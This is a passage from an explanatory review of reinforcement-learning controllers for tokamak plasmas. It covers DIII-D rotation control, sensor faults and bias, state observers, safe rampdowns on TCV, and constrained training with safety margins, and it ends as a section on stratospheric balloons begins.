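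Rotation matters partly because it affects the risk of tearing. The beams that heat the plasma also push it around the ring, but conventional controllers use them to regulate only the average rotation. Controlling the whole rotation profile requires coordinating several actuators, each of which affects more than one part of the plasma.

### Two estimates of the same plasma

RTCAKENN is a neural network that imitates CAKE, an automatic reconstruction that combines several diagnostics with physics codes and takes minutes or hours for a single moment of a shot. Shousha (2023), in *Machine learning-based real-time kinetic profile reconstruction in DIII-D*, trained the network on 18,959 such moments from 696 shots. It returns seven profiles in under 8 ms. On moments not used in training, its output had an average correlation of 0.972 with CAKE's, and errors were typically around 5 per cent, though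 larger for rotation.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* reports the first attempt at learned control of the rotation profile. The group trained a policy inside a model learned from ZIPFIT profiles, adding a little random noise to the policy's inputs. In DIII-D shot 203022, the policy took over at 1.5 seconds, and the target profile changed at 3 and 4.5 seconds. The rotation moved in the right direction but stayed offset from the target. In the learned model, with smooth profiles, the policy tracked similar targets well, so the group attributes the difference mainly to the noisier signals from RTCAKENN, which replaced ZIPFIT in the experiment.

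The reported rotation near the core also jumped after 4.5 seconds, although the new target called for only a small increase further out. The group looked for a tearing instability or another known event in the core but found no clear evidence of either. At about 5.2 seconds, the rotation moved back towards the target without help from the controller.

### A context vector and a converter

Much of the same team later developed a method that deals with both the hidden state and the change of signal. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) start from a model of the plasma learned from about 16,000 past DIII-D shots. The model's design comes from *Full Shot Predictions for the DIII-D Tokamak via Deep Recurrent Networks* (Char, Chung and colleagues, 2024). The network takes the present profiles and actuator settings and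 predicts a mean and a spread for the plasma's state one 20 ms step later. Like the critic in the TCV experiments, it is recurrent, so it carries a summary of the shot from step to step.

This summary can help to tell apart plasmas that look alike at one moment but then develop differently. Sonker and colleagues extract it and pass it to the policy as a context vector:

zₜ = f(oₜ, aₜ, zₜ₋₁)

Here oₜ is the observation and aₜ is the action. A recurrent policy could form its own memory, but it would have to learn what to remember from the reward alone, whereas the dynamics model learns from every next step in thousands of shots. The dynamics model is an ensemble of 25 networks, which is too many to run during a shot, so the group trained one small network to reproduce the average of the 25 networks' summaries. On held-out data, the small network captured about 64 per cent of the variation in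 that average.

The second component is the converter, a network that turns a smooth profile into an imitation of what RTCAKENN would have produced. The group trained it on about 5,000 shots that had both versions of the profile. For each smooth profile, it outputs a mean and a spread for the real-time values, and training uses a random sample from that distribution.

For each simulated shot, the program takes a starting point from a real shot, a target from another shot in the same session, and one of the 25 dynamics networks at random. At every step, the converter produces a noisy version of the smooth profile. The policy receives this version, the context and the target, and adjusts the microwaves, the gas supply and the power of two groups of beams. The dynamics network then predicts the next smooth profile. The reward and the critic use the smooth profile, so the policy learns to control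 the plasma itself and not just the noisy version of its profile.

The reward includes a remedy for the steady offset in the earlier experiment:

r = −‖e‖² − 0.1·(Δβₙ)² − 0.2·‖I‖², with Iₜ = 0.9·Iₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The error e is the difference between the target and the actual profile, and the middle term penalises changes in the normalised pressure. The leaky integral I is a running sum of errors in which older errors count for less. If the error stays constant, I settles at ten times its size, and the penalty per step rises from e² to 21e². The policy also receives I as an input.

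### How much the context helps

Sonker and colleagues compared five policies on 43 test shots, with 30 simulated repeats each, using smooth profiles. They ran the comparison in the recurrent model and again in a transformer-based model, to see whether a policy had merely learned to exploit errors in the recurrent model. The table gives the return, the sum of all rewards. Every reward is a penalty, so a return closer to zero is better.

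| Policy | Rotation, recurrent model | Temperature, recurrent model | Rotation, transformer | Temperature, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present observation only | −383 | −184 | −372 | −265 |
| Last ten observations and actions | −375 | −235 | −469 | −342 |
| Recurrent policy | −362 | −169 | −441 | −308 |
| Present observation and time | −316 | −177 | −418 | −271 |
| Context vector | −299 | −149 | −345 | −250 |

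The recurrent model's context, which summarises past readings, controlled both rotation and temperature better than a ten-step history of the readings themselves. It reduced the penalty for rotation by 22 per cent compared with the single-step policy and by 20 per cent compared with the ten-step history. For temperature, the reductions were 19 and 37 per cent.

But a policy that simply receives the time since the start of the shot does nearly as well on rotation. The 17-point difference is about as large as the standard error of either figure. This makes sense, because the context vector clearly separates the start of a shot, when the plasma current is still rising, from the steady phase that follows, but separates confinement regimes less clearly. Some of what the context provides may therefore be little more than the elapsed time.

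The context policy's advantage over the single-step policy also shrinks in the transformer model, to 7 per cent for rotation and 6 per cent for temperature, which is small enough to be partly chance. The other three policies do worse there than the single-step policy, which has no memory, probably because they had adapted to peculiarities of the recurrent model. Both models learned from the same past shots, so they may share errors that testing in both can't reveal.

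The group also tried planning during the shot by simulating many sequences of actions and choosing the best. The best version nearly matched the context policy on rotation but needed 42 ms per decision, compared with 0.29 ms for the trained policy. DIII-D's control cycle for this task is 20 ms, and collecting the measurements and running RTCAKENN takes 8 to 11 ms of that.

### What noisy signals cost

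All those returns are for smooth profiles. Sonker and colleagues then passed every observation through the converter to imitate real operation, and compared policies trained with and without it.

| Task and test model | Trained without converter | Trained with converter |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, recurrent model | −1,032 | −405 |
| Rotation, transformer | −1,544 | −482 |
| Temperature, recurrent model | −353 | −247 |
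| Temperature, transformer | −604 | −357 |

For rotation, switching from smooth to realistic signals lowers the context policy's return from −299 to −1,032, a loss more than eight times as large as the gain from the context in the same model. Training with the converter recovers most of the loss, but the resulting return of −405 is still worse than the memoryless policy's return with smooth signals. For this task, the quality of the measurements mattered far more than the design of the policy's memory.

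The comparison favours the converter because it supplied the signals for both training and testing. To check the converter against real data, the group fed recorded RTCAKENN profiles to the policies and compared the resulting commands with those the policies gave for the converter's signals at the same moments, finding a correlation of 0.968. The command from the real signal fell within the range of commands from the converter's samples 83 per cent of the time for rotation and 86 per cent for temperature. This is decent evidence that the converter imitates ordinary noise.

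The converter imitates sensor faults less convincingly. It draws a new random error at each step, so its errors tend to cancel over a few steps, but a broken or miscalibrated sensor can err in the same direction for a whole shot.

### Two shots on DIII-D

Sonker and colleagues ran the finished policies in two shots, one for each task. The figures cover the period from 1.5 to 4 seconds.

| Measure | Rotation (shot 206591) | Electron temperature (shot 206589) |
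|---|---|---|
| Average target | 139.5 km/s | 1.40 keV |
| Root-mean-square error | 27.4 km/s (20%) | 0.72 keV (52%) |
| Average bias | +10.1 km/s | +0.56 keV |

One keV corresponds to about 11.6 million °C, so the plasma in the second shot was on average about 6.5 million degrees hotter than requested. The temperature was already rising steeply when the policy took over. The policy cut the beam power at once and again when the target changed at 2.5 seconds, but the profile stayed above the target. The bias accounts for about 60 per cent of the mean squared error, so the leaky integral did not remove the steady offset in this shot.

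In the rotation shot, the reported rotation spiked sharply just as the policy started. The group attributes the spike largely to diagnostic errors. The policy responded as it would to a real spike and reduced the power of the off-axis beams. By 2.2 seconds it had slowed the plasma too much, and it then used the microwaves to bring the rotation back up.

The group presents the shots as demonstrations, and two shots can't show how often such a policy succeeds. Both used the complete method, so they also don't show whether the context or the converter helped on the real machine. Sonker and colleagues also note that training included no sensor or actuator failures, although both are common on DIII-D. This limit matters more for safety. The team had already had such problems with the microwave sources and beams during the earlier rotation experiment.

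### When the estimate hides the fault

Both policies depend on RTCAKENN. ECHO, the microwave optimiser that Farre-Kaga and colleagues tested on DIII-D, also takes its temperature and density profiles from this network, so a fault in it could give several controllers wrong inputs at once.

RTCAKENN has some protection against bad data. It rejects new data that exceed set limits, consist of zeros or carry an error flag, and keeps using the last valid data. During training, Shousha also replaced the laser-scattering or charge-exchange data with zeros or random values in a tenth of cases, so that the network would learn to infer missing profiles from the remaining data.

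The first experiment with RTCAKENN accidentally tested this. In shot 195928, a bug assigned every laser-scattering measurement the same position in the plasma, so the network received flat lines instead of electron temperature and density profiles. Its output still looked like a normal plasma, apart from some breaks in the curves. At two moments that Shousha examined, the average discrepancy in electron temperature and density was about 13 and 15 per cent.

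Shousha reports this as a sign of robustness, and it is one for an operator who needs some estimate to finish a shot. But a policy that used the network's output would have received plausible profiles with no indication that data from one of the main instruments was missing. The better a network fills in missing data using patterns in past data, the harder it is to notice the gap from its output. Using old data creates a similar problem, because a diagnostic that has stopped working appears to show a perfectly steady plasma.

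### A stored-energy reading with a 50 MJ error

Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, simulated an ITER-scale plasma and deliberately gave the policy controlling it a plausible but false reading. Every half second, the policy adjusts the plasma current, the beam power and the elongation to keep the heat energy stored in the plasma and q near its edge on target. Its seven inputs are the three actuator settings, the two targets and one reading of each controlled quantity. Training varied the plasma's properties and the actuators' effects but added no noise to the readings.

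In the bias test, the target for the stored energy was 270 MJ. After 100 seconds, the group added a constant error to the energy reading and let the simulation run on. Their results list the remaining error as the target minus the reading, averaged over the last ten seconds. With a bias of +50 MJ, that error was −3.3 MJ, so

reading = 270 − (−3.3) = 273.3 MJ
true energy = reading − bias = 273.3 − 50 = 223.3 MJ

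The true energy is 46.7 MJ below the target, or 17 per cent. The same calculation gives the other cases:

| Bias added | Target minus reading | Reading | True energy | True energy compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 MJ | +1.9 MJ | 268.1 MJ | 318.1 MJ | 18% high |
| −25 MJ | −1.0 MJ | 271.0 MJ | 296.0 MJ | 10% high |
| None | −2.0 MJ | 272.0 MJ | 272.0 MJ | 1% high |
| +25 MJ | −2.7 MJ | 272.7 MJ | 247.7 MJ | 8% low |
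| +50 MJ | −3.3 MJ | 273.3 MJ | 223.3 MJ | 17% low |

Choi and colleagues count a quantity as on target if its measured value is within 5 per cent of the requested value. All five runs meet this criterion, including two in which the plasma actually holds nearly a fifth more or less energy than requested.

The group reasonably presents this as sound feedback. They wanted to know whether the policy had memorised a set of commands for each target or was responding to the plasma. A policy with memorised commands would not have responded to the false reading, but nor would it have responded to a real change in the plasma. This policy reduced the beam power and elongation when the reading was too high and raised them when it was too low.

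The policy could not have done better with the information it had. Suppose the energy reading rises by 50 MJ while the actuators stay the same. Either the sensor is wrong, or the plasma has begun to hold its heat better, as can happen when the condition of the wall changes. In the second case, reducing the heating is correct. The policy receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it must issue the same commands.

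A conventional controller would make the same mistake. If the reading is y = x + b, where x is the true value and b the bias, integral control brings y to the target r. The plasma then settles at

x = r − b

and the whole bias has passed into the plasma. In the simulation, a bias of +50 MJ lowered the true energy by 48.7 MJ compared with the unbiased run, or 97 per cent of the bias. Better feedback only brings this figure closer to 100.

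The policy's dependence on the reading also helps when the simulator is wrong. Choi's group ran it without retraining on two plasmas with different heat transport, density and beam absorption. The combined error rose only from 3.2 per cent to 4.3 per cent in one and 5.3 per cent in the other. A controller that gives more weight to its sensor readings than to what it learned in training can compensate for an unfamiliar plasma, but will also follow a faulty sensor.

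A sensor that reads 50 MJ too low is more dangerous than one that reads 50 MJ too high, which only makes the plasma underperform. When the reading is too low, the policy adds heat until the plasma holds 318 MJ, while the operators' display shows 268 MJ. The policy also raises the elongation, which tends to make a plasma harder to hold in vertical position. In a disruption, more heat would then reach the wall. The simulation includes neither vertical motion nor disruptions, so it can't show how the run would end. Choi and colleagues suggest that a policy like this could be transferred to real tokamaks, where measurements have noise and bias. Their test supports this for noise-free control of an unfamiliar plasma, but it doesn't show that the policy tolerates bias.

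### Redundant sensors

Detecting a false reading requires evidence from outside the sensor that produced it. The simplest source is a second sensor that measures the same quantity. If the two disagree, there is a fault, and a third sensor can show which of them is wrong.

Magnetic sensors need this kind of backup. Nam and Seo (2026), in *Diffusion prior for KSTAR equilibrium reconstruction under sensor dropout*, list faults such as damaged coils, errors caused by radiation, and drift in the integrators, the electronics that add up a coil's signal over time. On KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak, 15 of 139 magnetic signals are permanently missing. Because of such faults, the designs of two future machines, DEMO and SPARC, include redundant diagnostics, and one method finds a faulty probe by comparing it with its neighbours. A learned system can badly need such protection. Nam and Seo cite a network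 for the American tokamak NSTX-U whose errors roughly doubled when a single probe read zero.

Their own experiment tested how well redundancy compensates for missing channels. They took recorded signals from 37 KSTAR shots, switched off a random part of the 124 working channels, and compared the result with a conventional reconstruction from the full set. The conventional code's estimate of the current inside the plasma changed by about 1 per cent with 20 per cent of the channels off, and by 12 per cent with 90 per cent off. The estimate from a generative neural network trained on past shots stayed within about 4 per cent of the full-set reconstruction throughout.

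Yet both methods matched the remaining sensors about equally well, even when their reconstructions differed widely, so agreement with those sensors doesn't show that a reconstruction is right. The network's good result also depended little on the magnetic readings. It came within 4.2 per cent using only the coil currents, the total plasma current and the main field. It did well because the test plasmas resembled earlier ones. Its stated uncertainty was also far too small. Intervals meant to contain the reference value 95 per cent of the time did so less than half the time.

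The experiment also assumed that someone already knew which channels to ignore. Comparing redundant sensors reveals a false signal only if the sensors fail independently, but the bug in shot 195928 corrupted all the laser-scattering data together. A power plant may have fewer sensors to compare. *The Fusion Equilibrium Challenge* (2026) asks researchers to reconstruct the magnetic field from coil currents and laser measurements alone, in case future reactors lose their magnetic diagnostics.

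### Physical laws as a check

Different sensors can also check one another when a physical law connects what they measure. Ampère's law says that the magnetic field added up along a closed loop depends only on the current flowing through the loop. For a ring of probes around the plasma, this means

Σ Δlᵢ · Bᵢ ≈ μ₀ · Iₚ

where Bᵢ is the field along the ring at probe i, without the part due to the coils, and Δlᵢ is the distance that the probe represents. A separate coil measures the plasma current Iₚ. If the two sides differ by more than the noise, at least one of the instruments is wrong.

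Joung, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian with Gaussian process based missing input imputation scheme*, used this equation on KSTAR to replace missing signals. If one probe's signal is missing, the equation determines it, but if two are missing, it determines only their weighted sum, which infinitely many pairs of values satisfy. The equation can also show that a probe is faulty, but not which one, and two opposite errors can cancel and go undetected.

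The group resolved the ambiguity by also assuming that the field varies smoothly from probe to probe. This assumption alone gave wrong values where the field changed quickly, but the two assumptions together worked. The group tested the method by hiding signals from intact probes, up to nine at once, and comparing the estimates with the real measurements. The method took less than 1 ms, fast enough for use during a shot, but it needs other software to supply a list of bad probes.

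A similar check, based on the conservation of energy, would have caught the sudden bias in Choi's simulation. An increase of 50 MJ within one control period of 0.5 seconds requires 100 MW of extra heating, about as much as the simulated plasma loses in total at its reference setting. The beams could deliver at most 40 MW because the plasma absorbed only 40 per cent of their power. The policy cannot reject such a jump because it receives only the present reading and has nothing to compare it with.

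Slow drift is harder to catch. If the bias grew to 50 MJ over several minutes, the policy would compensate continuously, so the reading would stay near 270 MJ and control would look excellent to an operator watching it. Meanwhile, the beam power and elongation would slowly fall even though the target had not changed. A check therefore has to include the actuator commands as well as the sensor readings, and it still has to distinguish a drifting sensor from a plasma that is holding its heat better.

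### Comparing readings with a prediction

A state estimator, or observer, does this kind of check continuously. *Model-based electron density profile estimation and control, applied to ITER* (2021) describes the procedure for plasma density. At each step, a physics model uses the last estimate and the actuator commands to predict what every sensor should report. The observer subtracts this prediction from the actual reading:

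residual = reading − predicted reading

It then corrects its estimate by a multiple of the residual, as a Kalman filter does. Small residuals are normal noise, but a large residual in one channel while the others agree with the model suggests a fault in that channel.

In *Applications of a novel model-based real-time observer for electron density profile control*, Pastore, Sauter and colleagues (2026) used such an observer in real plasmas on TCV. It combined measurements from a fast laser interferometer with slower but more detailed laser-scattering measurements. An interferometer infers density from the number of cycles by which the plasma shifts a laser beam. If it miscounts, the reading jumps by a fixed amount and stays wrong, a fault called a fringe jump. The observer can detect an affected channel and correct or discard it, so the density controller never acts on the false value. Pastore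 and colleagues used the observer to control the density near the plasma's edge in high-density shots, where fringe jumps are common, and recovered signals that the jumps had corrupted. The estimated edge density was about as precise as the laser measurements processed after the shot.

This is the best evidence here that a safeguard against false readings can work inside a control loop on a real tokamak. It concerns density, for which TCV has two independent instruments and a reasonable physics model. Temperature and rotation are harder to model. In *Real-time estimation of the electron temperature profile in DIII-D*, Morosohk and Schuster (2023) developed an observer for electron temperature, intended for use when diagnostics are too few or too noisy.

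Sonker's group already has some of the components of an observer for rotation. Their dynamics model predicts a mean and a spread for the next profile, so software could flag a reading far outside the expected range before it reached the policy. At present the group uses the model only to train the policy and supply its context. The context network runs on the same RTCAKENN profiles as the policy, so a false reading affects both.

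Such a check would also flag real events that were rare in the model's training data. According to the group, the spike in shot 206591 was mostly a measurement error, but nobody found the cause of the jump in shot 203022. A model trained on ordinary shots would have assigned both a low probability. Rejecting the spike would have prevented an unnecessary change in heating, but the controller might have ignored a real event in the core if the check had also rejected the jump.

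## Shutting a plasma down without crossing its limits

Operators who suspect a fault can stop most machines, but abruptly stopping a tokamak is unsafe because a plasma that loses its control or heating at full current is likely to disrupt. In a controlled shutdown, or rampdown, the control system gradually lowers the plasma current while shrinking and cooling the plasma, but this often fails. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) reports that most disruptions in a recent high-performance campaign at JET happened during shutdown. In one type of plasma there, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 MA raised the share of shots that disrupted from about 20 to about 50 per cent. *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants* (Chu, 2025) reports that rampdowns have scraped and scarred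 the inside of some machines.

### Why the current cannot fall alone

A tokamak plasma can hold only a certain density for a given current. The Greenwald fraction compares the density with this approximate limit:

f = π·a²·n / I

Here n is the average density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a is half the plasma's width in metres, and I is the current in MA. A disruption becomes likely as f approaches 1. Cutting the current from 140 to 40 kA without changing the density or the width would raise an f of 0.8 to 2.8. The density therefore has to fall with the current, but the particles take time to leave.

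The plasma's stored heat has to fall along with the current. βₚ, the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic pressure, is proportional to the stored heat divided by the square of the current, so halving the current alone quadruples it. But switching the heating off at once is dangerous. *On the timescales of controlled termination of tokamak plasmas* (Van Mulders and Sauter, 2026) explains that the plasma can drop suddenly into a state of poorer confinement, and the rapid loss of energy pushes it sideways. Impurities such as tungsten can then radiate away the remaining heat. Operators of a large machine will probably have to keep heating the plasma for much of the shutdown.

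The controller also has to make the plasma rounder as the current falls, because the current concentrates towards the centre, which makes a tall plasma harder to hold in vertical position. Making the plasma rounder reduces its volume, which is proportional to a² times its elongation κ, and so brings it closer to the density limit. If the number of particles N stays the same, f is proportional to N/(κ·I), so reducing κ from 1.6 to 1.3 at the same current raises f by 23 per cent.

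### How long a large machine needs

Van Mulders and Sauter estimate how fast the current can fall from the balance of magnetic energy inside the plasma:

V·I = d(½·L·I²)/dt + R·I²

V is the voltage around the ring at the plasma's edge, L is the plasma's internal inductance, and R is its resistance. The left side of the equation is the power flowing in through the edge. If V is zero and L and R stay constant, the current decays exponentially with a time constant of L/R, as the resistance turns the magnetic energy into heat.

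This time is 0.033 seconds for TCV, 2.87 for JET, 63.2 for ITER and 166.9 for DEMO, a planned power plant. In simulations of all four machines, the current could fall to a fifth of its starting value in about this time without a reversed voltage at the edge. A faster rampdown needs a reversed voltage, which drives a layer of current in the opposite direction around the outside of the plasma. Shrinking the plasma counteracts this effect and may allow a faster shutdown. The simulations leave out the extra heating and the time needed to stop the fusion reactions.

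ITER has to lower its plasma current from 15 MA to 3 MA, the level below which Van Mulders and Sauter expect a disruption to be harmless even without mitigation. Fitzpatrick tested whether tearing would interrupt the rampdown in *A simple model of current ramp down in the ITER tokamak* (2026). In his model, a plasma that started at about 4 keV came down safely in roughly 50 seconds. At twice the speed, the magnetic island formed by tearing came close to locking to the wall, and at four times the speed a disruption was almost certain. A colder plasma, heated only by its own current, would probably have disrupted before the rampdown began. The model treats the plasma as a straight cylinder carrying about 5 MA, so the times are rough, but the results support keeping the plasma hot at the start of the rampdown.

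If a safeguard on ITER detects that a learned controller has failed, it therefore can't just switch the controller off. Another controller has to steer the plasma for about a minute while conditions keep changing. The alternative, firing the pellet injectors, is a last resort.

### A model trained on 311 shots

In 2022 experiments on DIII-D, researchers improved rampdowns by trying a design, fitting a statistical model to the result and using the model to choose the next design. Mehta and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated experimental design of safe rampdowns via probabilistic machine learning* that these designs kept the plasma under control down to much lower current and energy than usual. According to Wang and Pau's group, the plasmas were all low-performance. The group wanted a model that predicts a rampdown before anyone tries it, because ITER-class machines can tolerate few failed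 attempts.

Their model for TCV combines equations from physics with small neural networks. For the stored heat W it uses

dW/dt = −W/τ + I²·N₁ − n·V·N₂ + P

where τ is the time the plasma takes to lose its heat, P is the power from beams and microwaves, and V is now the plasma's volume. The networks supply N₁, for heating by the current, and N₂, for radiation. A formula with fitted exponents gives τ, and another network can adjust it by at most 25 per cent. A similar equation describes the number of particles. Because the energy balance is built in, the networks have less to learn, and a badly trained correction can do only limited damage.

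The group had 442 past rampdowns, and trained the model on 311 of them and tested it on the other 131. Earlier models made only of neural networks often needed thousands of shots. The group then refitted the formulas for heat and particle losses on 44 low-current shots, and held none of these back for testing. Only five shots came close to the high-performance plasmas they wanted to shut down, and none of these had a complete rampdown. For most quantities, the error over a whole rampdown stayed within tens of per cent in 95 per cent of the test cases, but it was large in the worst cases.

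### A trajectory computed in advance

Wang and Pau's group used reinforcement learning to design the rampdown, but no learned policy controlled the plasma. The policy's only input was the time:

a = π(t)

For each moment, the network gave the beam power and the rates at which the current, elongation and width should change. After training, the group programmed the resulting curves into TCV's conventional control system by hand. During the shot, that system used the curves as targets, and the network did not run.

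To represent uncertainty, each simulated plasma had its own starting state and its own random factors for effects such as radiation, heat loss and errors in following the planned shape. Half the plasmas started with good confinement and half with poor confinement. A policy whose only input is time can't adjust to the particular plasma, so training favours one set of curves that works acceptably for nearly all of them. The group based the ranges of some random factors on past errors and chose others by judgement. Each factor stayed constant during a run, so the simulations had no random fluctuations over time.

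The model could simulate about 10,000 rampdowns per second on one graphics processor, which made this search practical. The target was a current of 40 kA and 500 J of stored heat. At every step before that, the policy paid a fixed penalty for time, further penalties that grew with the current and the heat, and penalties for crossing limits. The preprint of the same work, *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), lists the limits for the last four shots:

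| Quantity | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald fraction | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| βₚ | 1.75 | None |
| Growth rate of the vertical instability | 750 per second | None |
| Safety factor q near the edge | At least 3.2 | At least 2 |

The penalty for crossing a hard limit was 50 times the penalty for crossing a soft one. Each penalty applied only when more than 5 per cent of the simulated plasmas crossed the limit.

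An engineer can plot these curves before the shot and check them with a separate physics code, which is much harder to do for a network that reacts to measurements. A faulty sensor also can't affect the policy. But the planned curves stay the same whatever happens to the plasma.

### Nine shots on TCV

The experiment used nine shots. The table also includes two earlier ones with an unoptimised rampdown.

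| Shot | Rampdown | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 | Unoptimised | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 81635 | First optimised trajectory | Reached the target, then disrupted |
| 81741, 81745 | Tests to fix old control software | Used for debugging |
| 81751 | Optimised, software fixed | Lost vertical control and disrupted |
| 81830 | Retrained with shape errors | Ended at low current and energy |
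| 82875, 82876 | Retrained again | Ended below 40 kA |
| 82877, 82878 | Starting current raised from 140 to 170 kA | Ended below 40 kA |

The failure in shot 81751 occurred because the group had not included errors in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall in the training. The gap differed slightly from the plan, and the growth rate of the vertical instability rose about tenfold. The group then added random gap errors to the training. The new trajectories kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, where currents induced in the metal help to steady it. In shot 82875, similar gap errors hardly changed the growth rate.

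The trajectory that failed would have been the more stable of the two if there had been no gap error. Like Doyle's controller, it had little tolerance for small departures from its designers' model.

For the shots at 170 kA, the group computed the expected range of outcomes beforehand. The training data contained no rampdowns from this kind of plasma. In shot 82878, the stored heat and density followed the predictions well, and the largest errors came from poor control of the shape. In shot 82877, the beams lost power, and the plasma already had a tearing instability when the rampdown began. The model included neither event, and the plasma left the predicted range but did not disrupt. This result is encouraging, but the trajectory was computed in advance and could not have changed if the plasma had started to fail.

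The last five shots all ended at low current and energy. Even if 45 per cent of such rampdowns failed, five successes in a row would happen about one time in 20. The group also compared its shots with the five earlier high-performance ones. The improvement in stored heat was statistically significant, but the improvement in current was significant only when the two debugging shots were excluded. Allen Wang told MIT News that the team had "statistical confidence that we made things better", but in the published work the team urges caution because the samples are small and conditions in a tokamak drift from day to day.

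The winning trajectories were fairly simple. In all of them, the beam power dropped quickly at first and then more slowly. The group suggests that a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones, which means that much of the success may come from the simulator rather than from reinforcement learning.

### Starting a shutdown during the shot

A real emergency can begin at any time and from a plasma that nobody planned for. Wang and Pau's group suggest preparing a library of trajectories or adjusting the trajectory during the shot. 杨's *磁约束核聚变装置智能化控制运行技术研究* describes a "soft landing" controller for the Chinese tokamak HL-3 that would estimate the disruption risk throughout the shutdown and steer along a low-risk path. A policy trained against such an estimate could exploit the estimate's errors, as with the tearing predictor on DIII-D.

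*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited form of live response tested on TCV. During the shot, a network computed coil currents from the target shape and an estimate of the plasma's internal state. Conventional controllers then produced those currents and held the plasma's position. Because the target shape is an input, a signal during the shot can start an early rampdown. This happened in shot 87970, but the machine's protection system mistook the rampdown for a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused a real one. Engineers therefore have to design the early shutdown and the protection system together.

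### Four ways to train with a limit

The simplest way to give a learned controller a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the controller crosses it. The designer must then decide in advance how large the penalty should be. In the TCV reward, the time penalty was 5 per step and the penalty for crossing a soft limit was 1,000. If nothing else changed, a trajectory that crossed a soft limit for one step but finished more than 200 steps sooner would score better than one that stayed within the limit. For a hard limit, it would have to finish more than 10,000 steps sooner, which in practice should rule out most such trade-offs.

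Designers can also end a training episode as soon as the policy crosses a limit, as Degrave's group did for TCV's coil currents. Ending early penalizes the policy if each step earns points, but rewards it if each step of a rampdown deducts points. With 300 steps left at 5 points each, a policy that crashes the plasma immediately avoids losing 1,500 points. The penalty for a crash must therefore be more than 1,500 points, or the policy may learn to crash the plasma on purpose.

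In a constrained decision problem, the designer specifies the limit itself and not the price of breaking it:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward in a run, C the total cost of violations, and d the highest average cost allowed. A common method turns this into an ordinary reward R − λ·C and adjusts the multiplier λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(E[C] − d))

The step size η is a small positive number. While the average cost is above d, λ rises and the penalty for violations grows. When the cost falls below d, λ falls and the policy can take more risk for a higher reward. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty. But the algorithm measures E[C] in the simulator, so the limit holds on the real machine only if the simulator predicts violations accurately.

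A fourth approach limits the probability of a violation, P(violation) ≤ δ. Wang and Pau's group borrowed it from research on self-driving cars. They reasoned that a trajectory that avoids every limit in every simulated plasma would be dangerously slow. They enforced the probability limit with fixed penalties.

### Average limits and limits on each shot

The constrained problem limits an average, but a tokamak can disrupt in a single shot. Suppose the designer takes C to be the highest Greenwald fraction in a shot and sets d = 1. In eight shots out of ten the plasma loses particles as expected, and the fraction peaks at 0.9. In the other two it holds them longer, and the fraction peaks at 1.3. The average is

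0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.98

One shot in five goes well past the real limit, but the policy still meets its constraint because the constraint applies to the average, where shots that stay below the limit offset those that exceed it.

Setting C to 1 for a shot that crosses the limit and 0 for any other shot fixes this, because E[C] is then the probability of a violation. Here it is 0.2, so a constraint of E[C] ≤ 0.05 rejects the policy. The same training method can therefore enforce either kind of constraint. But this C treats a peak of 1.01 and a peak of 1.5 as equally bad, so a designer may also need to limit the size of violations.

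It also matters whether the 5 per cent threshold applies to each time step or to the whole shot. The TCV reward applied its penalties at each time step. If a program checks the threshold that way too, different plasmas can cross the limit at different times without triggering a penalty. For example, if 4 per cent cross it in each of five periods, and no plasma does so twice, a fifth of all shots break the limit. The risks of crossing several different limits can add up in the same way. And since risks below the threshold incur no penalty, the policy earns more reward by letting the risk rise to the threshold.

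### What a safety margin costs

So far we have assumed that the controller has the exact Greenwald fraction. In a real shot, both the density and the width are estimates, so the true fraction can be above 1 while the estimate is still below it. The controller therefore needs to leave a margin by keeping the estimate below a stricter limit.

Suppose the estimation error has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of σ = 0.06 (an invented figure). To keep the chance of a true violation at any one moment to 5 per cent, the estimate must stay below

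1 − 1.645·σ = 0.90

The cost is a slower shutdown. If the plasma keeps its width and loses particles exponentially with a time constant τₙ, the current can't fall faster than the density allows. Starting from a fraction f₀, the shortest time to go from current I₀ to I₁ is

t = τₙ · ln[(f₀/f_max) · (I₀/I₁)]

where f_max is the limit on the estimate. For a rampdown from 140 to 40 kA that starts at f₀ = 0.8, this gives:

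| Limit on the estimate | Chance that the true fraction is above 1 | Shortest rampdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.03·τₙ |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.13·τₙ |
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 1.25·τₙ |

This chance applies when the estimate is exactly at its limit. A limit of 0.9 makes the rampdown about 10 per cent longer, and a limit of 0.8, the same as the soft limit on TCV, about 22 per cent longer. If τₙ were a minute, the 0.8 limit would add 13 seconds, during which the plasma would still carry a dangerous current. In an emergency, a larger margin against the density limit therefore leaves more time for something else to go wrong.

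A margin based on ordinary noise also gives little protection against a faulty sensor. The software bug in DIII-D shot 195928 changed the estimated density by about 15 per cent. If an estimate were 15 per cent too low, the true fraction would be 1.06 when the reading was 0.9, and it could stay that high for the whole rampdown.

Some quantities change so steeply that a margin alone is impractical. In shot 81751, a small error in the gap raised the vertical growth rate about tenfold, so covering it with a margin would have meant planning for a growth rate about a tenth of the limit. Wang and Pau's group instead trained with gap errors and found a trajectory on which the same errors made little difference.

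## Slower systems: stratospheric balloons and building cooling

A plasma is poorly measured and changes extremely fast, so tokamak experiments alone can't show which problem causes more trouble. Stratospheric balloons and the cooling plants of large buildings can't be fully measured either, but they change slowly enough for a controller to take minutes over each decision. Learned controllers have run both for weeks or months.

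### A wind estimate with its uncertainty

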